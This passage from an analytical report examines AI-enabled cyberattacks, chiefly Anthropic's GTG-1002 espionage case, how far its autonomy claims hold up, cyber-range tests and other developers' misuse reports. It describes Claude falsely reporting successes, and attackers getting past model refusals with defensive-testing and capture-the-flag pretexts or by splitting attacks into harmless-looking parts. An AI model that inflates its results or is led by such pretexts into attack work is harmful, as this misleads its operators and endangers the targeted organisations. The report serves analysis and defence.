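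Anthropic called hallucination "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". It is an obstacle mainly for attackers who need accurate results, such as spies reporting to a ministry. A criminal who tries a thousand targets may not mind if half of the reported successes are false, as long as the others are real.

### Detection and response

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Graham said that one of the company's automated systems raised an alert, which led to a human investigation. This was better than in the extortion case, which investigators found through ad hoc hunting, but two weeks is still a long time because a model can find and exploit a flaw in an afternoon.

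Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken so long. Graham said the attackers had disguised their network, split the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should itself set off an alarm, but legitimate security staff make such requests all day. To catch GTG-1002, Anthropic had to connect activity across accounts that each looked fairly ordinary.

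Over the ten days of the investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have remained active for part of that time. During the same period, it notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It also gave technical indicators of the attack to partners, including other AI developers with which it had information-sharing agreements.

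Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It also began developing methods for investigating operations spread over many accounts. These methods address the group's technique most directly, because a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack whose parts are harmless on their own. Anthropic has not published results showing how much sooner the new systems would have caught the campaign.

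### Why release such models?

At the end of its report, Anthropic argues that it should keep developing and releasing models, even though people can misuse them on this scale, because the abilities the attackers used are also crucial for defence. A model that can find a flaw for an intruder can also find it for the system's owner, who can then fix it. Anthropic adds that its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign.

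Royal Hansen, a vice president at Google, made a similar case to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He argued that defenders far outnumber attackers and can use the same kind of automation to find and repair flaws. Google has built an agent that repairs vulnerable code.

The argument is strongest for organisations that can act quickly on what a model finds, and many can't. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified at the same hearing, cited Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median repair took 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in a median of five days. When both sides can find flaws faster, the side that can act on them sooner gains more, at least until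 defenders speed up their repairs.

Graham also argued for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Because the hackers had to use an American company's model, that company could detect them, stop them and tell the government. If they had their own equally capable model, he said, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". This is an advantage of models that run on their developer's servers, but it depends on the developer noticing the misuse, and in this case the group got into several organisations first.

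Neither argument shows that every customer needs access to all of a model's abilities. A developer can limit what a released model will do in cybersecurity, or give full access only to defenders whose identity the developer has checked. Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. In September 2026 it reported that safeguards on its more advanced Fable and Mythos models greatly reduced the models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and that it had found no malicious cyber activity on them. The attackers in that report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

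## How well the claim of AI autonomy holds up

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002's campaign is widely cited outside the company. Representative Josh Brecheen repeated it at the December 2025 hearing. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite it in arguing that the campaign marked a qualitative change in how attackers use AI. Both took the number from Anthropic, which estimated it from its own records of the group's activity.

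### What the figure refers to

Anthropic and its staff have described the 80 to 90% figure in several ways. In its full report, Anthropic describes it as the share of "all tactical work" that the model did independently, and puts the operators' contribution at 10 to 20% of "total effort". In its web summary, Anthropic applies the figure to the whole campaign. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was a share of the work that had previously required humans, but his written statement describes it as a share of the campaign's tasks.

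The AI's share of the tactical work could differ a lot from its share of the whole campaign, or from the share of human labour it replaced. Tactical work excludes strategy, such as choosing targets, and probably excludes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part. If engineers spent weeks on the framework and those weeks count as part of the campaign, the human share goes up. Comparing the model with earlier human work is also difficult because hacking teams already automate some of what they do. A team without Claude would still have run a network scanner, so the model's scan didn't replace human labour.

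Anthropic says it inferred the figure from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for people to have typed each command. But a script working through a list that a person wrote can also send several requests a second, so speed alone doesn't show who decided what to do. The request rate also depends on how many copies of the model the group ran. Ten copies that each act once every two seconds produce five requests a second in total.

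Anthropic adds that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and treats this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human. The imbalance is good evidence that the model read the files, but weaker evidence that it worked unsupervised, since a model that read ten thousand records and wrote a one-page summary for its operator would produce the same pattern.

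Anthropic does not explain which activity patterns it used, what counts as a task, how many tasks there were, or how it weighed a routine scan against writing a new exploit. It has not published logs, prompts or the number of messages the operators sent. According to CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, complained that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene or how reliable the model's output was. The range is wide and its endpoints are round numbers, so it may be an informed judgement by investigators who had read the logs rather than a count.

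### Time, actions and decisions

The figure of 3 to 5% for the operator's share of the time assumes that short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones. The two worked examples in the full report allow a rough check of how much the range widens without that assumption. In the break-in, if the shortest review went with the longest run, the human share was 2 minutes out of 242, or just under 1%. If the longest review went with the shortest run, it was 10 minutes out of 70, or about 14%. The database example gives nearly the same range.

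Counting actions instead of minutes gives a different result. For the break-in, Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation. For the database, it lists nine actions by Claude and two by the operator.

| Measure | Human share, break-in | Human share, database |
|---|---|---|
| Time, fastest human and slowest model | 0.8% | 1.4% |
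| Time, slowest human and fastest model | 14% | 14% |
| Actions Anthropic lists | 12.5% | 18% |

The time estimates reach Anthropic's 10 to 20% only when the operator is slow and the model is fast. The operators may have done a lot of work that the examples leave out, such as checking Claude's claims, or Anthropic may mean something other than time by "effort". The action counts fit the stated range much better and also fit Graham's description of a share of tasks, but Anthropic has not said it counted this way.

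An action count also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Scanning the target is one line in Anthropic's list, but it could involve hundreds of requests. If a campaign took 1,000 requests and six human approvals, counting each one would put the human share at about 0.6%. Grouping the nine database steps into three (logging in, copying the data and sorting it) would raise the human share of the same campaign to 40%.

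The degree of autonomy looks different again when measured by who made the decisions. Anthropic estimates that humans made all the critical decisions in a campaign (four to six of them) and Claude made nearly all the smaller ones.

Who was in charge depends on who made the decisions, however much of the work the model did. GTG-1002's operators picked the targets, and the model waited for their approval before a full break-in. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a human checked Claude's output or sent the model back to work, and Klein told the publication that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release announcing the hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), uses a similar label in its headline, "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

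Anthropic's description of an attack "executed without substantial human intervention" is fair about how little of the work people did, but misleading about who was in control. Human operators still controlled the attack, though only loosely, since they approved the work in large blocks.

### What the critics said

Many security specialists objected first to what Anthropic had left out. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or digital fingerprints of its files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published none. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that defenders therefore could not tell whether they were also victims. A security consultant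 who goes by Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with its partners. This answers the charge that it gave defenders nothing, but it doesn't help a chemical manufacturer without an information-sharing agreement, and the public still can't check the story. Other companies have published more. The Stack notes that Volexity, a security firm, released indicators in October 2025 with its report on UTA0388, a group it believed was linked to China and used language models. Volexity inferred the use of AI from several signs, including nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns, because no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic, by contrast, could observe the model's activity directly.

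Beaumont's other complaint was that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. She found the 90% figure hard to accept and saw the operation as a hybrid, with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but says the way the model coordinated them was new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, likewise called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that the AI had largely driven the coordination.

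A model can act very independently while using ordinary tools, but those tools make the percentage harder to interpret. When Claude starts a scanner that checks thousands of addresses, the model makes one decision and an old program does the rest. If Anthropic credited all of that activity to the AI, the figure partly measures automation that hackers have had for years.

The campaign also mostly failed. Murray suggests that Claude's false reports of success might explain why the group got into only a few of about 30 targets, and he doubts that the attackers could have made the model much more reliable than it usually is. This is a good reason to question how useful the AI was, but it is weak evidence of how much of the work the AI did, since a model can do nearly all the work badly. Nobody has published a human team's success rate against the same organisations for comparison. Seun Ajao,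 a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the story was probably overstated but counted the low success rate among the details that "ring true". A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power would have had little reason to report so many failures.

The most hostile critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The Stack noted that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had to back down from a claim that one of its models could find complex security flaws, after security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

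Anthropic gains from a reputation for powerful models and careful monitoring, and Graham used the case to argue for chip export controls that the company already supported. But Anthropic also told customers and Congress that spies had used its product for about two weeks before the company noticed. LeCun had an interest too, because his employer had released models openly. These motives are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't establish whether the figure is right.

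### Corrections and later explanations

Anthropic first wrote in its web summary that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November 2025, the day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which matches the full report and lowers the peak rate by a factor of hundreds.

The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, so Anthropic's inference that people did not enter each command still holds. But a modest script could produce the corrected rate, while the original number implied machinery on an enormous scale. It is reasonable to want the underlying data after an error of that size in one of the main pieces of evidence.

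Anthropic did not correct its attribution to the Chinese state, but it added reasons after publication. Klein gave some, and in December Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the network the group had used to disguise itself and reach its Claude accounts contained technical evidence for the attribution. Graham also called the group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, whereas Anthropic had written of a "Chinese state-sponsored group". The attribution is now better explained, although the added reasons all come from Anthropic. An error about who the attackers were would not change how much of the work Claude did.

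### Whether anyone else has confirmed it

The trade publication SC Media noted that claims of this kind usually gain support from published indicators, third-party validation and government statements, and cautioned that verification takes time. More than a year later, no victim, government or outside security firm appears to have published its own evidence about the campaign.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its account of the campaign from Anthropic's report, so its letter asking Anthropic to testify is not independent confirmation. The MITRE ATT&CK entry also relies on published reports. It lists the group's techniques, which an offensive-security specialist known as djnn had complained were missing from Anthropic's report, but it adds no independent observation of the attack.

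Repetition can also introduce errors. Coates, the investor who appeared beside Graham, wrote in his prepared statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had attacked multiple targets "across the United States". He cited Anthropic, but Anthropic had reported targets in several countries without saying how many were American.

To check the 80 to 90% figure, someone independent would need to read the session records. A victim could confirm that an intruder got in, when, and what the intruder took, and its logs might also show commands arriving faster than a person could type them. An intelligence agency might be able to confirm who was responsible. Neither would normally know how often an operator corrected Claude between commands, because that exchange took place on Anthropic's service and in the group's own framework. Anthropic could arrange an independent review of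 the records under a confidentiality agreement, without releasing attack methods or naming victims.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Outsiders can't rerun the campaign, but they can test whether a model is capable of such an intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and security flaws. The agent receives a goal and works without human help.

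One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover choosing a target or getting through the outer defences. There are no human defenders, and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Evaluators record how many steps the agent completes and how often it completes the whole attack.

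AI agents did poorly in early tests of multi-step cyberattacks but have since improved. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that each tenfold increase in computing power added a roughly similar amount of progress. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026 for a simulated attack on a company. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. That was nearly six times as many steps as the best model had completed 18 months earlier, though no public model finished the attack.

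Those results make it unlikely that the Claude models of September 2025 could have completed a long intrusion alone. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that month, would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a fairly small token budget. If an attack consisted of ten such tasks in a row and the model could not retry any of them, it would complete all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An attacker can improve those odds with retries, a larger budget and a person who catches mistakes between stages. GTG-1002's framework gave Claude short tasks and brought in a human at several points, as a competent group would do with a model that had these limits.

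Models passed this threshold in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

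| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

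Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range so far. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it, so the agent has to find its own. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, although a setup error gave the model a head start. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

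Mitrokotsa argued in November 2025 that AI had difficulty linking complex phases of an attack without human validation. That is no longer true of the best models, at least on simulated networks. It was probably true of the model GTG-1002 used, and a result from December 2026 can't show otherwise. Tests on simulated networks also can't show what happened in the campaign, since a group with a fully capable agent might still insist on approving every break-in.

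The test conditions also differ from those of a real attack in ways that mostly help the model. The evaluators switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and no security team was watching the network. GTG-1002 had to deceive a model whose safeguards were on and attack organisations that might notice. The institute cautioned in May that its evidence did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

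A model can also depend on information people give it, which a count of approvals would miss. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated networks in which an agent has to break into three machines in sequence. Kimi K3 completed the sequence 15.4% of the time with the least information about the task and 55.7% of the time with the most. No human stepped in during either set of runs, so by the usual measures the model was equally autonomous in both. If GTG-1002's operators gave Claude detailed information about each target, they contributed more than their few minutes of review. Anthropic has not published the prompts that would show how much they told it.

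## How typical the two cases were

Neither of Anthropic's two cases was typical of how criminals and spies used AI in 2025. In most of the misuse that developers described that year, a person asked a model for advice or code and then carried out the attack themselves. Reports from the second half of 2026 describe many more intrusions in which agents did the hacking. The reports don't show what share of all attacks these intrusions make up, because developers mostly write about the cases they find most striking.

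### What OpenAI found

In October 2025, between Anthropic's two disclosures, OpenAI described three groups that had used ChatGPT for hacking. It found no evidence that its models had given them new tactics or abilities. Across the 40 or more networks it had reported since early 2024, it repeatedly saw attackers fit AI into the way they already worked.

One of the three was a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several accounts to write and debug parts of programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for components that looked harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere. According to OpenAI, its models did not run any of this person's tools, so ChatGPT was an author in the sense used earlier. It had much the same role for a cluster of Korean-language accounts, most of which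 were each used for a single technical task.

The remaining group overlapped with UTA0388, the China-linked hackers whom Volexity had also investigated. Its members used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to repair their malware. OpenAI considered them competent but unsophisticated. They discussed details of encryption but protected their traffic with one fixed key. They also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

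OpenAI's 2026 reports are mostly about scams and propaganda. In the February report, the case that comes closest to AI carrying out an operation itself is a fake dating agency that targeted men in Indonesia. Advertisements led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, where human scammers took over much of the conversation. The chatbot deceived victims without a person approving each message, although people handled the later demands for money.

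Later reports cover influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese networks that posted comments about data centres and tariffs under false identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a self-described expert institute whose index of national "sovereignty" favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers similar deceptions by Russian and Iranian operators. The posts from August and September 2026 on OpenAI's *Security* page cover defensive products, a campaign to copy the company's models, and incidents involving the models themselves. None of their titles mentions a break-in run by a customer.

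Attackers have also used OpenAI's agents. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents did the routine work, and the novice left serious gaps in the operation. This person fits the definition of vibe hacking much better than GTG-2002's skilled operator did.

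### What Google and Microsoft found

Google's reports cover a wider range of hacking cases. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran and China using Gemini at every stage of their operations, mainly for advice and writing. A suspected Chinese attacker, for instance, asked Gemini for help with unfamiliar cloud systems.

Another attacker with links to China had already compromised a system and asked Gemini to find weaknesses in it. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a hacking competition on practice systems, and received useful answers. The attacker later used the same pretext when asking for help with phishing and breaking into other software. The cover story resembles GTG-1002's claim to be doing defensive tests, but here a person still had to act on the advice.

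By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had noticed attackers becoming interested in agents. APT31, a Chinese group, had Gemini analyse weaknesses in specific American targets while trying out software that connects a model to hacking tools, the kind of scaffolding GTG-1002 had built. But Google had not seen any state-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities", and it had no evidence of anyone using the autonomous agents that one underground tool was advertised as creating. These findings, published three months after Anthropic described GTG-1002, suggest that few groups were doing anything similar with Gemini at the end of 2025.

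Google's assessments then changed quickly. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. In a prominent case, AI's probable role was still in writing code, helping a criminal group create the two-factor login exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, that their own errors probably interfered, and that the software was patched after Google told its makers.

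The September report from Google Threat Intelligence Group has "From Prompting to Autonomy" in its title. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarises the report's main finding as that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces that the "era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promotes a Google product that defends against them. Google has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, but less than a year earlier its own analysts were playing down the novelty of what they saw, so the change probably also reflects new evidence.

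Microsoft reported in March 2026, much as Google had earlier, that attackers mostly used models for advice and writing. Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote in February 2026 that malicious actors were using AI tools to "assist" in cyber operations.

### Malware that asks a model for commands

Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run. An ordinary malicious program contains all its instructions, so antivirus companies can recognise it by its code. If a program requests part of its code from a model, they have less code to recognise.

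APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used such a program against Ukraine in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and it was the first malware the group's analysts had seen query a language model in a live operation. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it prompts Qwen, an open model, for commands that gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It runs the model's output without checking it and sends the results to the attackers.

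As with PROMPTSPY, this counts as execution by the model. But the model decides almost nothing, because the attackers wrote the requests in advance and specified what to collect and where to put it. Qwen doesn't see the stolen files or choose the next step, whereas Claude did both for GTG-2002. The attackers could easily have written the same commands themselves.

HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025, works in a similar way. It prompts Gemini for code that downloads a second malicious program, then runs the code in the computer's memory without saving it to disk. The request contains nothing obviously malicious, so a safeguard that checked only that request would be unlikely to block it. Google suspects that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing the idea.

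Other programs were further from practical use. PROMPTFLUX had a function that used Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid detection, but its developers had disabled the part that would install the new version. Google judged that the program could not compromise a victim's device. PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to generate its attack scripts, was a proof of concept.

QUIETVAULT, which attackers used in real operations, gave the model a larger role. The program steals the credentials that programmers use to publish code. It also looks for AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine and instructs them to search it for more secrets. Because these tools belong to the victim, the attacker would not need an account that an AI developer could ban.

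| Case | Reported by | Model's main role |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | OpenAI, October 2025 | Author |
| China-linked phishing group | OpenAI, October 2025 | Author |
| Attacker posing as a competition player | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Adviser |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Executor with almost no choice |
| QUIETVAULT | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Executor, on the victim's own AI tool |
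| HONESTCUE | Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Executor with almost no choice |
| Exploit for two-factor login | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Author |
| Novice who breached 14 companies | Fadilpašić, June 2026 | Executor |

Anthropic's two cases stood out because a model worked its way through a network over many steps, which did not happen in any of the other cases from 2025.

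### A year of banned accounts

Case studies can't show what most attackers do. The best attempt to find out is an analysis that Guru and colleagues published in June 2026. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in that period, but the researchers included only those for which they had enough detail to identify the attackers' methods.

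They summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods from each summary, and matched them to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, the broad goals that attackers pursue. A typical account used the model for 16 techniques.

| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
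| Developing malware and other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most attackers wanted help making malicious tools and hiding them. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, which requires an intruder to adapt to what is on the network. Fewer than 12 used it to operate the remote-access services that intruders often use to move between machines. Both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 had their agents work inside victims' networks, so in this respect they were in a small minority.

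The analysis doesn't directly count advisers, authors and executors, because MITRE's catalogue doesn't distinguish them. Someone who asked for a program that steals files might have an entry for data collection even if the model never touched a victim's computer. The model itself carried out lateral movement in at most 54 accounts, and probably fewer. But a model could also execute a different stage without lateral movement, such as copying a database from a server open to the internet, so the overall share of executors could be higher than 6.5%.

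About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these people had a tool that could run commands, and they still used it largely to write software. This makes the low figure for lateral movement more informative, because it shows that access to an agent doesn't make an attack autonomous. Guru and colleagues also found that attackers who used only the chat interface were, on average, about as risky as those who used only agentic coding tools.

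### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account an "AI Risk Enablement Score" from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail.

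Suppose, for illustration, that each part of the score runs from 0 to 1 and all three have equal weight. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent ends up, without meaning any harm, with a working program that could spread between computers. The threat from this person's intentions is 0, the model's contribution is 0.9 and the potential impact is 0.6. Multiplying the three gives 0, while averaging them gives 0.5, or 50 out of 100.

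Guru and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they chose addition. They want the score to show which cases deserve a defender's attention, and a case in which a model gives a working weapon to someone who never asked for one clearly does. A score of zero would hide the failure of the safeguards. Addition also preserves a warning about an attacker who has built malware with the model's help but has no known victims yet.

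The score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An account that scores 60 isn't twice as likely to cause damage as one that scores 30. The score also depends on Anthropic's judgement of how much its model contributed, which outsiders can't check without the underlying records.

By Anthropic's own measure, the espionage campaign was an extreme case in the year it took place. GTG-1002, the group behind it, received the maximum risk score of 100, and Guru and colleagues call it the highest-risk actor they had observed. The group used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group connected its techniques, using an agent to carry out one stage after another.

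### Whether attackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two periods, a 23-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Guru and colleagues think the main reason is that attackers began asking for more help inside networks they had already entered. Some of the details support this. In the second half, finding user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated exfiltration 6.2% more common, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%. These changes are fairly modest compared with the jump in risk scores, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16.

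Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues concede. If Anthropic became better at spotting serious attackers, those attackers would make up more of its bans even if their numbers had not changed. Improvements in Claude could also have contributed. One part of the score measures how much the model added to the harm, so the same person making the same request might score higher with a more capable model. In that case, the risk would have increased without any change in attackers' behaviour.

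### Who is missing from the figures

An analysis of banned accounts leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch, and skilled groups are probably better at avoiding detection. GTG-1002 spread its work over many accounts that looked fairly ordinary, and a group that did this a little more carefully might not appear in the data. The figures for lateral movement and other advanced uses therefore understate how common these are among all attackers.

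The requirement for enough detail probably has the opposite effect. An agent that works on an intrusion for hours leaves a long record, whereas somebody who asks two questions about a phishing email leaves very little. The sample therefore probably overrepresents heavy users. Even so, only 6.5% of the accounts used the model for lateral movement. The share among all the people who try to misuse Claude for hacking could well be smaller.

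Banning attackers' own accounts doesn't stop them from using stolen access. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attackers who obtained other customers' API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, and ran their attacks on those customers' accounts. The activity appears under the legitimate owner's name, and the owner pays for it. One activist working alone did this for a month.

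The figures also come from a single company. PROMPTSTEAL used an open model on Hugging Face's service, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have had a record of it. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no record with any developer. The data end in March 2026, before several of the intrusions described next.

### The cases of 2026

AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's next large collection of cases, published on 10 September 2026. Anthropic picked unusual cases, so that proportion doesn't apply to misuse in general, but the cases show how several unrelated groups came to work much as GTG-1002 had.

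#### Russian espionage

The actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 spied on governments, diplomats and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure also includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, so the number of victims may be lower.

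The group's most distinctive use of AI was to maintain its malware. Agents checked whether security products could detect its programs. When one did, the agents repeatedly altered, rebuilt and retested the program until none did. Defenders normally gain some time by publishing a way to recognise a piece of malware, because its owners must rework it before using it again. Anthropic argues that an attacker with such agents could now adapt faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory".

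Claude rebuilt the malware and carried out parts of the intrusions, running commands on victims' systems, collecting credentials and moving through networks. The operators directed this work and chose each target. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency and design information for a drone's vision system.

The group also compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and tampered with the service, which let it direct malware at guests of interest. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. The method was therefore known outside Anthropic, unlike most of GTG-1002's campaign, but Microsoft's description doesn't confirm what Claude did.

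#### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50014, wanted data they could sell or use for extortion. Many of their intrusions began with exposed credentials. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had forgotten to remove.

Another affiliate specialised in attacking companies that hold data for other companies. After breaching one software provider, it took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep a user signed in, from over 40 organisations' accounts in Microsoft's cloud. This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all the work.

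The number of tokens is weak evidence of how independent the agents were. A single copy of a database can contain thousands of tokens, and an ordinary script could extract them. The more relevant work came earlier, when a person or an agent had to find the database, understand an unfamiliar system and get access to it. The phrase "nearly all of the work" has the same weakness as the 80 to 90% estimate for GTG-1002, because Anthropic doesn't say what it counted.

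The speed matters regardless of who made the decisions. In another breach, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If that happens overnight, the theft may be complete before the victim's security staff arrive in the morning.

#### Students and a lone activist

Smaller groups ran similar operations. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking team, included two undergraduates studying computing in Hunan. It used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, including while its members were away. One of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. An agent can easily report flaws that are not real, but the team confirmed several of these in its own laboratory. The team targeted about 50 organisations and stole student data from an education company.

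GTG-50029 was one French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, though a small party's website is probably much easier to enter than a large technology company. The activist also used Claude to build a search engine for stolen personal data, which let anyone look up people associated with the targeted political movement by name. An attack of this size by one person would have been unusual a year earlier, and in this case the model both wrote the attack and carried it out.

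#### An AI company's own system

GTG-50020 was a Russian-speaking criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one company and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. The actor then turned to the AI industry.

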